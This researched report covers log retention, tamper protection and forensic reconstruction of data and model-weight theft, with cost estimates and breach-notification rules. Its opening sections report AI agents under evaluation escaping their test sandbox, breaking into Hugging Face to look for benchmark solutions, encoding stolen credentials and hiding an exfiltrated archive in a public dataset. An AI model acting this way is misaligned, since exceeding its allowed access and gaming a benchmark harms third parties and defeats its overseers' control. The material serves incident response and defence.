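A company can also have a language model sort its alerts. The best-documented test of this came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They escaped their test environment through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages, and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the benchmark's solutions.

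Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records. The company said it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals. The company did not give a false-alarm rate, so the case shows that such a system can find a real intrusion but not how many harmless events it would also flag.

The system also rated the severity of what it found too low. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system connected the signals but did not page the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* agrees about the severity but reports that signals from several security tools were not correlated. The base-rate problem applies here too, because if a system pages staff for every moderately suspicious event, most of the pages will be false alarms.

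The delay mattered because the agents worked over a weekend. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and that the company cut their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Dubach also notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on credential and key stores. Like blocked reads of the weights, these blocked operations are good triggers for alarms.

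Elastic replayed the intrusion through its own AI triage product, which grouped the alerts into a single chain of attack. But the replay used mock data, so it doesn't show how well the product would work on a real company's ordinary traffic. Elastic also lists habits that Hugging Face's responders noticed in the agents, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a skilled step with a malformed command. It recommends using these only as context for other alerts. This is especially sensible for storage logs, because ordinary download software also repeats requests.

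### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events in its first disclosure, on 16 July, and published an account titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. The company's replay of the incident lists 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. According to noze, 7,677 of those actions took place on 11 July.

Much of this timeline came from the intruding agents' own logs. The agents ran the campaign from a machine they had taken over at another provider. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Its staff then matched the agents' actions against the company's own logs. Few victims of theft can expect to obtain the thief's records, so an ordinary investigation is unlikely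 to produce such a complete timeline.

There were too many actions for staff to read by hand, so they had AI agents build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

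A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, according to noze, because the agents had encoded the rest. The investigators recovered the others after working out the encoding. If the company had stopped at the plain search, many stolen credentials would have stayed in use.

When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether the intruders had accessed any customer's or partner's data, and it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The 27 July account identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the benchmarks.

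Accounts still differ on how much the agents took. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted three partial datasets in its post-mortem, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, since one is for datasets accessed and the other for datasets extracted. OpenAI later described a 16 MB archive, a 731 MB file, four private code repositories and some rows from private datasets.

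These amounts are tiny beside a checkpoint. Even the 731 MB file is less than 0.04% of 2 TB, and it downloads in about 0.6 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. Hugging Face reported that its flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database, but Dubach points out that this finding covers only the machines and logs the company examined. The finding is also compatible with the loss of smaller files.

One of the transfers would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary use of Hugging Face, where customers routinely upload files to datasets. The agents encrypted the 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on the site. A log of reads from the private dataset is more useful here than a log of uploads, because far fewer people have a reason to read that dataset than to upload files.

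OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice what its agents were doing when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep on 27 June. In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of that server the day before.

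The alert was real, and the responders correctly matched it to an approved job, but the approval did not cover what the agents were doing in that job. Matching works as a test only if the job's record lists the buckets the job may read, the networks it may contact and roughly how many bytes it should transfer. Responders can then compare the activity with those limits.

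## How long should records be kept, and who can delete them?

Hugging Face could reconstruct so much of the intrusion into its systems partly because its staff started investigating within days, while the company still had its logs. Suppose a company deletes its logs after 90 days and discovers an intruder on day 120. Its logs go back only to day 30. If the thief broke in on day 1 and copied the weights on day 10, the investigator will find no record of either event. If the thief broke in on day 1 but copied the weights on day 40, the investigator will find a record of the copying but not of the break-in.

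Log deletion also continues during an investigation. If the investigator in the example took fifteen days, the same time Notion waited for its list in the Fireworks case, the logs would by then start at day 45, and the record of the copy on day 40 would be gone too. The first response to a credible alert should therefore be to suspend log deletion.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. A 90-day log looks ample compared with either figure.

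Intruders engaged in espionage had been inside for a median of 122 days, so at least half had entered a month or more before the start of a 90-day log. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities and so have valid credentials from the start. Some intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that spies install on network equipment, lasted nearly 400 days.

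A median doesn't show how long the longest intrusions last. If eleven intrusions lasted 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 20, 40, 122, 200 and 400 days, the median would be 14 days, but the mean would be 75, and three would outlast a 90-day log. Mandiant attributes the recent rise in the actual median largely to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer.

These figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and that Mandiant investigated, so they may leave out the longest ones. Kutscher advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days. Google sells log storage and could profit from this advice, but the arithmetic still supports it. For model weights, 122 days is a better planning figure than 14, since spies and insiders are among the most likely thieves.

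### What the providers keep

The table gives the default period first, then the longest available. "No limit" means that the records last until the customer deletes them.

| Record | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management events | 90 days; no limit for copies in a bucket | 400 days, fixed; no limit for copies in a bucket | 90 days; no limit for copies in a bucket |
| Read logs | None until enabled; then no limit in a bucket | None until enabled; then 30 days, adjustable to 3,650 | None until enabled; then 30 days in the analysis service, adjustable to 12 years |
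| Metrics | 15 days by the minute, 63 days by five minutes, 455 days by the hour | At least 6 weeks; up to 24 months in less detail for some metrics | 93 days |
| Flow logs | None until enabled; then no limit | None until enabled; then 30 days, adjustable to 3,650 | None until enabled; then no limit in a storage account |

The documented Google and Azure retention periods were current in 2025, but a company should check its own settings because an engineer may have shortened a period years ago to save money.

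Amazon's free 90-day event history is awkward to search. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, each search covers one account in one region and can filter on only one attribute besides the time. A company with ten accounts in five regions would need 50 searches to look up one stolen key. To avoid this, it can create a trail, which copies new events to a bucket of its choice. AWS says a trail can store one copy of management events past the 90-day limit and that additional copies may cost extra. The trail doesn't include events from before it was created.

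AWS also has CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store that keeps events for up to 3,653 days, or about ten years. AWS closed it to new customers on 31 May 2026, though existing ones can continue using it. Older advice to use CloudTrail Lake is out of date for a company starting now, which would need to keep its log files in a bucket and query them there.

Metrics lose detail as they age. AWS's *Why can't I retrieve data points for Amazon CloudWatch metrics* explains that one-minute figures become five-minute figures after 15 days and hourly ones after 63. A 2 TB copy that took 27 minutes still adds 2 TB to an hourly total, but the investigator can no longer tell when in the hour it began. CloudWatch keeps the hourly figures for 455 days. *Amazon S3 Storage Lens metrics glossary* says that AWS's separate storage dashboard keeps free metrics for only 14 days and paid metrics, which add activity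 figures, for 15 months. Exporting one total per bucket per day to ordinary storage costs almost nothing and removes these limits.

### Searchable and archived records

A company may not be able to use the logs it keeps right away. US federal rules now distinguish searchable logs, on which staff can run detections immediately, from retrievable logs, which someone has to prepare first (Vought, 2026, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*). Preparation may mean moving files out of an archive or loading them into an analysis tool. Getting files back from the cheapest cloud archives can take half a day or more.

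The delay is tolerable when an investigator wants to know what a thief took last winter, but it's a serious problem when the thief may still be inside and the investigator needs to find every bucket that a stolen credential has touched. In its August 2026 guide, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that retention is not enough if staff can't search the right data in time. It also says that keeping everything in expensive storage is often unnecessary (both quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging*, 2026).

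### What a year of read logs costs

Storage prices make a year of logs look cheap beside the cost of recording them. The estimate below is for a training bucket that receives a billion reads a day, and it uses these assumptions:

- Each record takes up 1,500 bytes, about the length of AWS's sample event.
- Compression cuts this by 85%, as it did for Yelp's logs. (Yelp was compressing a different kind of log, so the real figure may differ.)
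- Ordinary storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month and the cheapest archive $0.001, roughly AWS's long-standing US list prices.

**uncompressed size = 1 billion × 1,500 bytes × 365 ≈ 548 TB**

**compressed size = 548 TB × 15% ≈ 82 TB**

| What the company keeps | Stored data | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, searchable | 20 TB | $5,600 |
| One year, archived | 82 TB | $1,000 |
| One year, half searchable and half archived | 82 TB | $11,800 |
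| One year, searchable | 82 TB | $22,700 |

These costs assume the log already covers the full retention period, and they exclude charges for retrieving archived files. At AWS's price per event, recording the same reads costs $365,000 a year. Cutting the retention period from a year to 90 days would save about $17,000, less than 5% of the cost of recording. A company that can afford to record the reads can probably also afford to store the log for a year.

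Sending all 548 TB of records to a security-monitoring product would cost $274,000, assuming a price of 50 cents per gigabyte taken in. CISA warns against using such a product as the main store, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), partly because of the expense and partly because the product may alter records as it takes them in. Those changes are permanent if nobody keeps the originals, so it's better to keep the original files in a bucket and send the product only the records needed for monitoring. Searching the whole year of compressed records in the bucket would cost about $410 at AWS's price of $5 per terabyte.

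Access logs for the weights cost even less to keep. A thousand machines that each load the example checkpoint once a day produce about 10 TB of compressed logs a year, which cost $2,700 a year to keep searchable. There is little reason to delete these logs after 90 days, or even after a year.

### Full records or daily totals

A company could instead reduce old logs to one row per principal, bucket and day, recording the number of bytes read. If 500 principals each read 20 buckets every day, a year of these records has 3.65 million rows and takes up 730 MB at 200 bytes a row.

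| Question | Full read log | Daily totals |
|---|---|---|
| Did this principal read from the weights bucket in March? | Yes or no, with the times | Yes or no, with the days |
| Did it copy a complete checkpoint? | Usually answerable, object by object | A total of 3 GB for the whole period rules it out; 2,000 GB leaves it open |
| Which model and version did it read? | Answerable if the log includes versions | Unknown |
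| Where did the requests come from? | Network address | Unknown |
| Whose data was in the stolen files? | Answerable with a list of what each file held | Unknown |

Totals are therefore more useful for ruling out a principal than for proving that it stole data, and they can rule one out only if the original log was complete. They also provide a long baseline, so a quarterly auditor's access no longer looks new every time.

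Suppose the serving role's total for one day in March is 6 TB. That is normal if three machines started that day but alarming if only two did, so the company has to keep the scheduler's records for as long as the totals. It also helps to add the number of different objects and a separate total for addresses outside the company. Even with these additions, the table would be much smaller than the full log.

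Nobody can correct a total after the records behind it are deleted. If the query that produced the totals left out copies made by the storage service, every total will be permanently too low. Help Net Security reports that the CISA guide's list of ways a log can fail includes summaries that prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate.

AWS offers ready-made five-minute summaries, which it describes as covering who used a resource, how often and what they did. AWS doesn't mention bytes, so a company that wants byte totals should probably calculate its own.

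A sensible compromise is to keep full records of training-data reads for a year and daily totals for several years after that. The company can afford to keep full records of reads of the weights for the whole period.

### Official rules

In 2021 the US government set much longer retention periods than most companies use. Several agencies had lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies got into government networks through a software update. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), also known as Memorandum M-21-31, required agencies to keep most logs, including CloudTrail, S3 access logs and Amazon's flow logs, for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper, slower cold storage. For Google's logs, including its records of reads, the active period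 was 6 months. Agencies had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which are enormous, for only 72 hours.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed the deadline for reaching the highest required level of logging.

That same year, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged sign-in tokens to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed because it paid for a log, not included in the standard plan, that recorded when someone opened a message. Microsoft then agreed to give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra charge, and doubled the default retention from 90 days to 180. These changes apply to audit logs for email and office software, not to the log of reads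 from Azure storage.

Vought rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, saying that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12. But the highest level with a deadline in its scoring table, "Advanced", requires only 3 months of searchable logs, and agencies have until early July 2027 to reach it.

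Neither memorandum binds private companies, though Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* predicts that the new one will become a benchmark for them. It is a weak benchmark for an AI company, because twelve months of records would not reach back to the start of a 400-day intrusion. The old 30 months would have covered it with more than a year to spare. The new periods are a compromise for agencies with thousands of systems of varying importance. A company protecting one bucket of weights has an easier problem, and could follow the old rule for less than $7,000 a year in the example above.

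### The case for keeping less

Privacy is a stronger argument than cost for short retention, because a read log also shows which employees work on which project, at what hours and from which network address. European data-protection law sets no fixed time limit for such records, but it requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose. Google Cloud keeps no audit logs for public resources, which it says helps protect users' identities.

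Old logs are also useful to thieves, because they contain the names of buckets and files and show which credentials can open them. File names in a dataset may even include a customer's name. Keeping more old records also means that a court can demand more and the company's lawyers have more to read.

These objections are weaker for the weights bucket, where machines make nearly all the reads. For training data and people's own accounts, the company can replace names with codes after a few months and store the key to the codes separately. An investigator can still follow one principal through the log and ask for the name when there is a reason. Keeping only daily totals after a year also removes most of the detail about people's working habits.

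### Who can delete the logs

These retention periods only help if nobody deletes the logs early. If the logs are in the same account as the weights, an intruder who gains administrator rights there could delete the logs and disable the tools that would detect the deletion. CISA therefore describes logging as "a security-critical capability".

The first protection is to keep logs in a separate account where the administrators of the training and serving systems cannot delete anything. CloudTrail can send its files there directly. S3 server access logs delivered as files go first to the account that owns the bucket, so a program has to copy them to the log account. The program should run often, because the logs are exposed until they are copied. Google Cloud always keeps the original management events in the project that produced them, so if the company also sends copies elsewhere, an investigator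 can compare the two versions.

Write-once storage protects logs from the log account's own administrators. The company sets a period during which nobody can change or delete a file. In the strictest mode of Object Lock, Amazon's version, even the account's most powerful user can't shorten that period. If a log locked this way turns out to contain passwords or customers' data, the company can't delete it until the period ends. It makes sense to try a lock of a few days first and check what the logs contain.

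Hashes show whether someone has altered a file. CloudTrail can produce an hourly list with a hash of each log file it delivered, and AWS signs the list. Each list also includes the previous list's signature, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. A company that makes its own hashes has to store them away from the logs, or anyone who can alter the logs could change the hashes to match. Hashes can't reveal reads that the provider never recorded. Young told agencies to check the hashes periodically and whenever someone opened a log, which is still good practice because a check run only after a theft may find that the logs were altered a year earlier.

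The last protection is an alarm on any change to logging, including changes to filters, destinations and retention periods. On Google Cloud, for example, nobody can disable the log of refused requests, but a filter can keep its entries out of storage. The providers record many of these changes in logs that customers can't turn off. Amazon's 90-day history is immutable, and changing a trail doesn't affect it. Google always logs its management events.

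Some failures happen without anyone changing the settings, such as a full disk or a broken copying program. The company can catch these by having a program read a small test file every hour and raise an alarm if no matching record arrives. The alarm has to allow for each log's normal delay.

M-26-14 requires "two-gate approvals" at its top level when agencies retire old logs, which presumably means two separate sign-offs. At that level, people also get access to logs only when they need it. Both rules are easy to copy, and they protect staff because no one person can be suspected of secretly deleting evidence.

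### Old checkpoints and datasets

Companies can also reduce what there is to steal by deleting old checkpoints and datasets. A 90-day training run that saves one 2 TB checkpoint a day produces 180 TB. Keeping only the final checkpoint and three earlier ones reduces that to 8 TB. This doesn't protect the final model, which most thieves would want, but it keeps them from studying how the model developed. Deleting old datasets does more good, because each may hold data about different people.

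However, deleting files makes it harder for investigators to tell what was stolen. Suppose the read log shows that a thief read `run-42/step-90000/part-07` in March, and the company deleted that file in April. The log has the file's name, but perhaps not its size, and certainly not whether it held a finished model or a failed experiment. Google's logs may not even show when the file was deleted because, according to Google Cloud, they don't track changes made by its automatic deletion rules.

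Dated inventories fill this gap. Each should list every object in the bucket with its version, size, hash and creation date, along with a plain description of the model or dataset it belongs to. The provider can generate most of this automatically, but the company has to add the description. A daily inventory misses files created and deleted between listings, so the log of writes is worth keeping too. The company should keep inventories at least as long as the read logs, in the same protected account.

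A deleted file may also still exist. If versioning is on, the storage service keeps the old version when someone deletes or overwrites an object, and anyone with the right permission can read it. An investigator can therefore open the exact version recorded in the log. But a company that thinks it has deleted 86 old checkpoints may still be storing all of them. It needs a second rule that removes old versions after a set time, and its inventories have to include those versions.

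Soft delete keeps deleted objects recoverable for a limited time. Google Cloud keeps them for seven days by default, and someone has to restore an object before reading it. The restoration is a useful warning sign, since few people have a reason to bring back an old checkpoint. Google Cloud always logs the restoration of a whole bucket, but it logs the restoration of a single object only if the customer has enabled Data Access logs for writes, not just reads.

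A legal hold overrides all of these rules. When a company expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, its lawyers can order staff to preserve certain files, and the storage service can block their deletion until someone lifts the hold. After a theft, the hold should cover the logs and inventories first, because their normal deletion date may be only days away. It may also have to cover the stolen checkpoint or dataset, even if the company had planned to delete it. Moving the held copy to a separate bucket that training and serving machines can't access reduces the risk of keeping it. Almost nobody should read that bucket, so an alarm on every read would be practical.

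## What can be established when records are missing?

A company that deletes nothing can still lack a record it needs because the record was never made. *CloudTrail Data Events*, published in 2021 by the cloud consultancy tecRacer, describes an intrusion into an AWS account. The intruder found an application that would run code sent from outside, took access keys from the application's configuration files, and used them to search the account for more secrets. AWS's management events recorded this search, so responders could tell the customer which keys to replace.

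They also established that the intruder could reach every S3 bucket in the account. But they could not check what the intruder had downloaded, because nobody had switched on read logging. The intruder then stopped suddenly and never came back. The intruder may have found nothing of interest in the buckets, or may already have had everything worth taking, and the surviving records fit both explanations.

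### A scale of findings

The tecRacer team could prove that the intruder had been able to read the files, but not that the intruder had read any. A company that announces "unauthorised access" could mean either. It is clearer to separate six findings, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Finding | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The data was exposed | A public setting, leaked credential or similar opening, with dates | Whether anyone used the opening |
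| A stolen credential could read it | Proof that the thief held the credential, and the permissions in force at the time | Whether the thief looked in the bucket |
| The thief listed it | A successful listing request | Whether the thief opened any files |
| The thief read it | Successful read requests, with objects and bytes | Where the bytes went, if a company machine read them |
| It left the company's control | A read from an outside computer, a copy to someone else's bucket, or matching traffic out of a compromised machine | Whether the thief still has it |
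| Someone found a copy outside | A file with the same contents | Who took it, when and how |

On Azure, as Azed and colleagues explain, outsiders can read a container without a credential only if the storage account allows anonymous access and the container itself grants it. An investigator who has confirmed only that the account allows anonymous access has not yet shown that the data was exposed.

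A theft doesn't have to involve every step in the table. A thief who already knows a file's path can read it without listing the bucket, so the lack of a listing is weak evidence that nobody read the file. A copy found outside the company proves that the data left, even if the company has no logs.

Proving that data was read can be difficult even with logs. Mitiga complained that Google's log entries did not distinguish downloads from metadata lookups. Veronica Marinov, who wrote Mitiga's advisory, said in Dark Reading's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?* that investigators had sometimes been unable to tell what had happened from other providers' logs too. An investigator should not report an ambiguous entry as a proven read unless a byte count confirms it.

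### Reconstructing the theft

Suppose a company learns that an intruder held a research engineer's credential for ten days. The response team has already suspended log deletion, but it also has to preserve the compromised machines. The tecRacer team advised a complete reinstallation even though it thought the intruder was unlikely to have gained extra privileges. Reinstalling is sensible for security, but it destroys evidence unless someone copies the disks first. The risk of losing evidence can be greater on training clusters, which may automatically replace a faulty machine and discard its disk.

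If read logging was off, the team should turn it on, but AWS warns that server access logs may omit some requests in the first hour after a customer enables them. If the team redirects existing logs to a safer bucket, some records may still go to the old one for about an hour, so the investigator has to search both.

The next task is to determine the period of compromise. In the tecRacer case, the intruder's address belonged to a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's address, and the web logs showed exactly one request from it to the vulnerable application. The responders doubted that anyone would succeed on the first attempt, so they searched further. They found a burst of rapid requests through Tor, an anonymity network, apparently from the intruder testing for weaknesses. If they had searched only for the VPN address, they would have put the start of the attack too late.

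The period ends when the thief's access stopped working, which may be later than when the company noticed the theft. When the company replaces an Azure account key, for example, Azure records the change as a management event, so an investigator can date it. If either end is uncertain, the investigator should use the longest plausible period when working out what the thief might have taken.

The team then lists what the credential could reach under the permissions that applied during those ten days. These may differ from today's, so the team has to work backwards through the management events to reconstruct them. Some permissions are more powerful than they look. Azed and colleagues note that Azure's Contributor role lets its holder retrieve the account keys, which give access to every file. The Reader role lets its holder see that a storage account exists but gives no access to the files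 inside.

Any further credential the thief found extends the list. tecRacer's intruder looked for secrets in two services built to store them, in deployment settings, in machines' start-up data and in the templates for launching new machines. The team has to work out what each secret gave access to, then check whether any of those places held more secrets. It can stop when a round of checks finds no new ones.

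The team also has to work out which files the buckets held during those ten days. If the company kept no dated inventories, the logs of earlier legitimate reads can help. S3 server access logs include each object's full size, so the record of a serving machine's download in March can show the size of a file that someone deleted in April. Training jobs' logs often include the names of the checkpoints they saved.

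It makes sense to collect the reads only now, because the team knows which dates, credentials and files to search for. The engineer was probably using the same credential for ordinary work, so the team has to separate the engineer's reads from the other user's by network address, session and client program. Reads that could belong to either should stay on the list of possible thefts.

An investigator could miss reads in Azure's logs for two reasons. A read through a signed link does not appear in the company's sign-in logs, so an empty sign-in log doesn't rule one out. And if a request breaks off partway, Azure may record its status as "Unknown". A search limited to successful requests would then miss it, even though the thief may have received part of the file.

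The team checks the reads in the log against the bucket's count of bytes sent. When the log has a gap, the count still sets an upper limit on how much anyone could have taken during that time. Compression doesn't weaken this limit, because the bucket sends each file as stored and the thief can compress it only afterwards.

The compromised machines may show what happened after data was read from the bucket. Copying tools often log their own transfers, and a thief may leave behind an archive, a list of files or a command history. A thief who controlled the machine could have altered any of these, so they are most convincing when the flow logs show a transfer of the same size. The team should also list the files that were already on the machine when the thief arrived, since the thief could have copied those without reading the bucket again.

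If someone finds a copy outside the company, the company can compare its hash with the original's. A matching SHA-256 hash shows that the contents are the same, but not who took the file or how. If the company had already given the checkpoint to a partner, the copy may have come from the partner.

A hash mismatch proves much less than a match, because changing one byte, repacking the files or converting the weights to lower precision all produce a different hash. The company can apply the same conversion to its own checkpoint and compare the results, or compare the weights directly. With training data, a thief and the company may both have downloaded the same public text, so a match on files that the company wrote or labelled itself is better evidence.

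### Minimum and maximum sets

The reconstruction produces a minimum set, which is everything the records prove the thief read, and a maximum set, which is everything the thief could reach that the records do not rule out.

In the example, suppose that the engineer's credential could read 5.1 TB, divided among four collections:

| Data | What the records show | Minimum set | Maximum set |
|---|---|---|---|
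| Current checkpoint, 2 TB | Complete read log, with reads of 26 of the 40 files from the thief's address | 1.3 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Older checkpoint, 2 TB | Complete read log, with no reads by the credential | Nothing | Nothing |
| Licensed text, 600 GB | No reads by the credential on nine days, and no log for day 6, when the bucket served 150 GB in total | Nothing | 600 GB |
| 4-bit test copy of the current checkpoint, 500 GB | No read log and no byte count | Nothing | 500 GB |
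| Total, 5.1 TB | | 1.3 TB | 2.4 TB |

The thief could have taken at most 150 GB of the 600 GB of licensed text, but all 600 GB belongs in the maximum set because any file might have been taken. If the text contains personal information, the company can't tell which people to warn.

The test copy is important despite its size because it would run as a model, while the 26 files in the minimum set would not. The company has therefore proved the theft of a fragment, but because of the bucket set up for testing, it cannot rule out the theft of a complete working model.

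Which set to use depends on the decision. A company should use the maximum set when deciding whether to plan for someone else having its model. If it accuses a named person of theft, it should claim only the minimum set, and it must also show that this person was the one using the credential.

More records can bring the two sets closer together. AWS notes that its usage reports may include requests missing from the server access logs. These reports don't identify individual reads, but if one shows that the test bucket sent out only 3 GB in the ten days, the thief cannot have downloaded the complete model from that bucket.

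### No evidence of access

A company can truthfully say that it found "no evidence of access" even if it had no log to search. The statement is evidence that no access occurred only if the company searched a complete log.

Suppose that before checking the read log, investigators think there is a 30% chance that the intruder copied a particular dataset during the ten days, judging by what the intruder seemed to want and how far they got. The log is complete except for one of those days. Any copying would have taken place within a single day, and each day is equally likely. The investigators search the log and find no record of a copy.

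Imagine 1,000 intrusions like this one. In 300 of them, the intruder copies the dataset. In 270 of those, the copy falls on a day with a log and leaves a record, so an empty search rules them out. That leaves 30 intrusions with a copy on the missing day and 700 with no copy at all:

**30 ÷ (30 + 700) ≈ 4%**

If read logging was off, the log would be empty after all 300 intrusions with theft and all 700 without theft. An empty log therefore doesn't change the chance of theft, which stays at 30%. Both companies could issue the same statement, although theft is seven times as likely at the one without logs.

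The general formula uses *p* for the starting chance of a copy and *m* for the chance that the log would have missed it:

**chance of a copy after finding no record = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)**

| Days missing from the log | Starting chance of 30% | Starting chance of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 4% | 29% |
| Three | 11% | 55% |
| Five | 18% | 67% |
| All ten | 30% | 80% |

An investigator might start with an 80% chance of theft if the intruder had listed the dataset and prepared a place to send it. Nine days of clean logs would then lower that to 29%, about where the other investigator began.

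These results depend on two assumptions that often fail. One is that a copy was no more likely on the day with missing records than on any other day. If the intruder switched the log off, a copy was probably much more likely that day. Assigning half the chance of a copy to that day raises the estimate from 4% to 18%, and the tampering is itself a reason to use a starting estimate above 30%.

The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise a copy if the log contained one. The engineer was using the same credential, so investigators might mistake the theft for the engineer's ordinary work. If they would recognise a copy only 80% of the time, the chance of missing one rises from 10% to 28%, and the resulting probability of theft rises from 4% to about 11%.

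Other records can fill the gap. If a working counter shows that the bucket served less data on the missing day than the dataset contains, nobody could have copied the whole dataset that day. A bandwidth cap can also rule out a full copy. Under the earlier 30-day cap, only about 67 GB of the 2 TB checkpoint could leave in a day, so nobody could have copied all of it in a single missing day. Companies with unreliable logs therefore have a good reason to limit transfers.

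### Scattered losses and solid gaps

The share of records missing from a log is a poor measure of how much theft could have gone unrecorded. A ten-day log with one missing hour is about 99.6% complete by time, but it is far less useful to an investigator than a log missing 0.4% of its records at random.

At that rate, each 50 GB file of the example checkpoint would lose about 12 of its roughly 2,980 records. The chance of losing every record for even one file is effectively zero, so the investigator could still prove that the thief read all 40 files.

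A missing hour is different because one copy's records fall close together in time. At 10 Gbit/s a copy takes 27 minutes, so two full copies could fit in the hour without leaving a record. If the hour went missing for an innocent reason, the formula still reduces a 30% starting chance to about 0.2%. That low figure doesn't apply if the gap began just after someone used the stolen credential to change the logging settings.

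Random losses do matter for training data made of small files. In the earlier example of 20 million files, each file might produce only one record. Losing one record in a thousand would leave 20,000 files with no record of being read, even though the log showed that the thief read nearly all the files around them. Investigators could reasonably infer that the thief read those too, but they still belong in the maximum set. That uncertainty is important to someone whose medical history is in one of them.

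An unlogged bucket is the worst gap because it lasts for the whole intrusion. A company that logs 49 of its 50 buckets can report 98% coverage and still have no record of access to the fiftieth. A thief needs only one copy of a dataset. If the same dataset is in three buckets, one of them unlogged, and a thief was equally likely to use any of them, ten days of clean logs from the other two lower the probability of theft only from 30% to 12.5%. The unlogged bucket may also have looser permissions, which would make the thief more likely to choose it.

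Investigators can look for gaps in the log by checking for reads that should be there. If the scheduler shows that a serving machine loaded the model at 03:00 but the log has no reads at that time, some of the log is missing. In a bucket that nobody normally uses, a period with no records could mean that records are missing or that nobody read anything. The hourly test read described earlier distinguishes the two, because every hour should then contain at least one record.

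### How the law treats uncertainty

Before these questions are answered, a company may have to decide whether to warn people. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal information, so they matter more for training data and customers' files than for model weights. The laws differ in what a company should assume when it cannot tell whether a thief read the data.

The *Breach Notification Rule*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, puts the burden of proof on healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle their data. They must treat any disclosure of health records that violates the privacy rules as a breach, unless they can show a low probability that it compromised the data. In assessing that probability, they must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who obtained it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed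 it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Without a read log, an organisation will struggle to show that nobody viewed the data, so it has to rely on the other factors. HHS does not define "low probability" as a number, but 30% would be hard to call low, while 4% arguably is. If the organisation has to notify people, it must do so without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If it decides not to notify, it should keep the risk assessment that justified the decision.

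The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar presumption to the financial institutions it regulates. Its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) requires them to assume that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless they have "reliable evidence" that it did not or could not have. The FTC uses "access" to mean the opportunity to view data and "acquisition" to mean viewing it. It presumes acquisition because it is difficult to tell whether access led to it, the same difficulty the tecRacer team had.

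In the FTC's example, an employee loses a laptop in a public place. The company can rebut the presumption if it recovers the laptop and forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files. The nearest equivalent in cloud storage would be a complete read log that shows no reads by the thief. An earlier draft of the rule would have let institutions judge whether misuse was likely. The FTC dropped this test partly because institutions could avoid reporting by underestimating that likelihood. Institutions must now report an incident that involves at least 500 consumers within 30 days of discovering it.

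Neither US rule requires notification for properly encrypted data, but this exemption is unlikely to apply if someone stole a storage credential. Cloud storage normally decrypts a file for any principal with permission to read it, so the thief would receive readable data. The FTC also treats data as unencrypted if an unauthorised person accessed the key.

The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the FTC's presumption matches the federal health rules but not the states' breach-notification laws. A company with missing logs could therefore have to report to a federal agency, while its duty to report under state law would be more open to dispute.

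European law has no such presumption, but it gives companies much less time to report. They must notify the regulator of a personal-data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators, says in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a company is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can first carry out a short investigation, and the 72 hours may not have started during that time.

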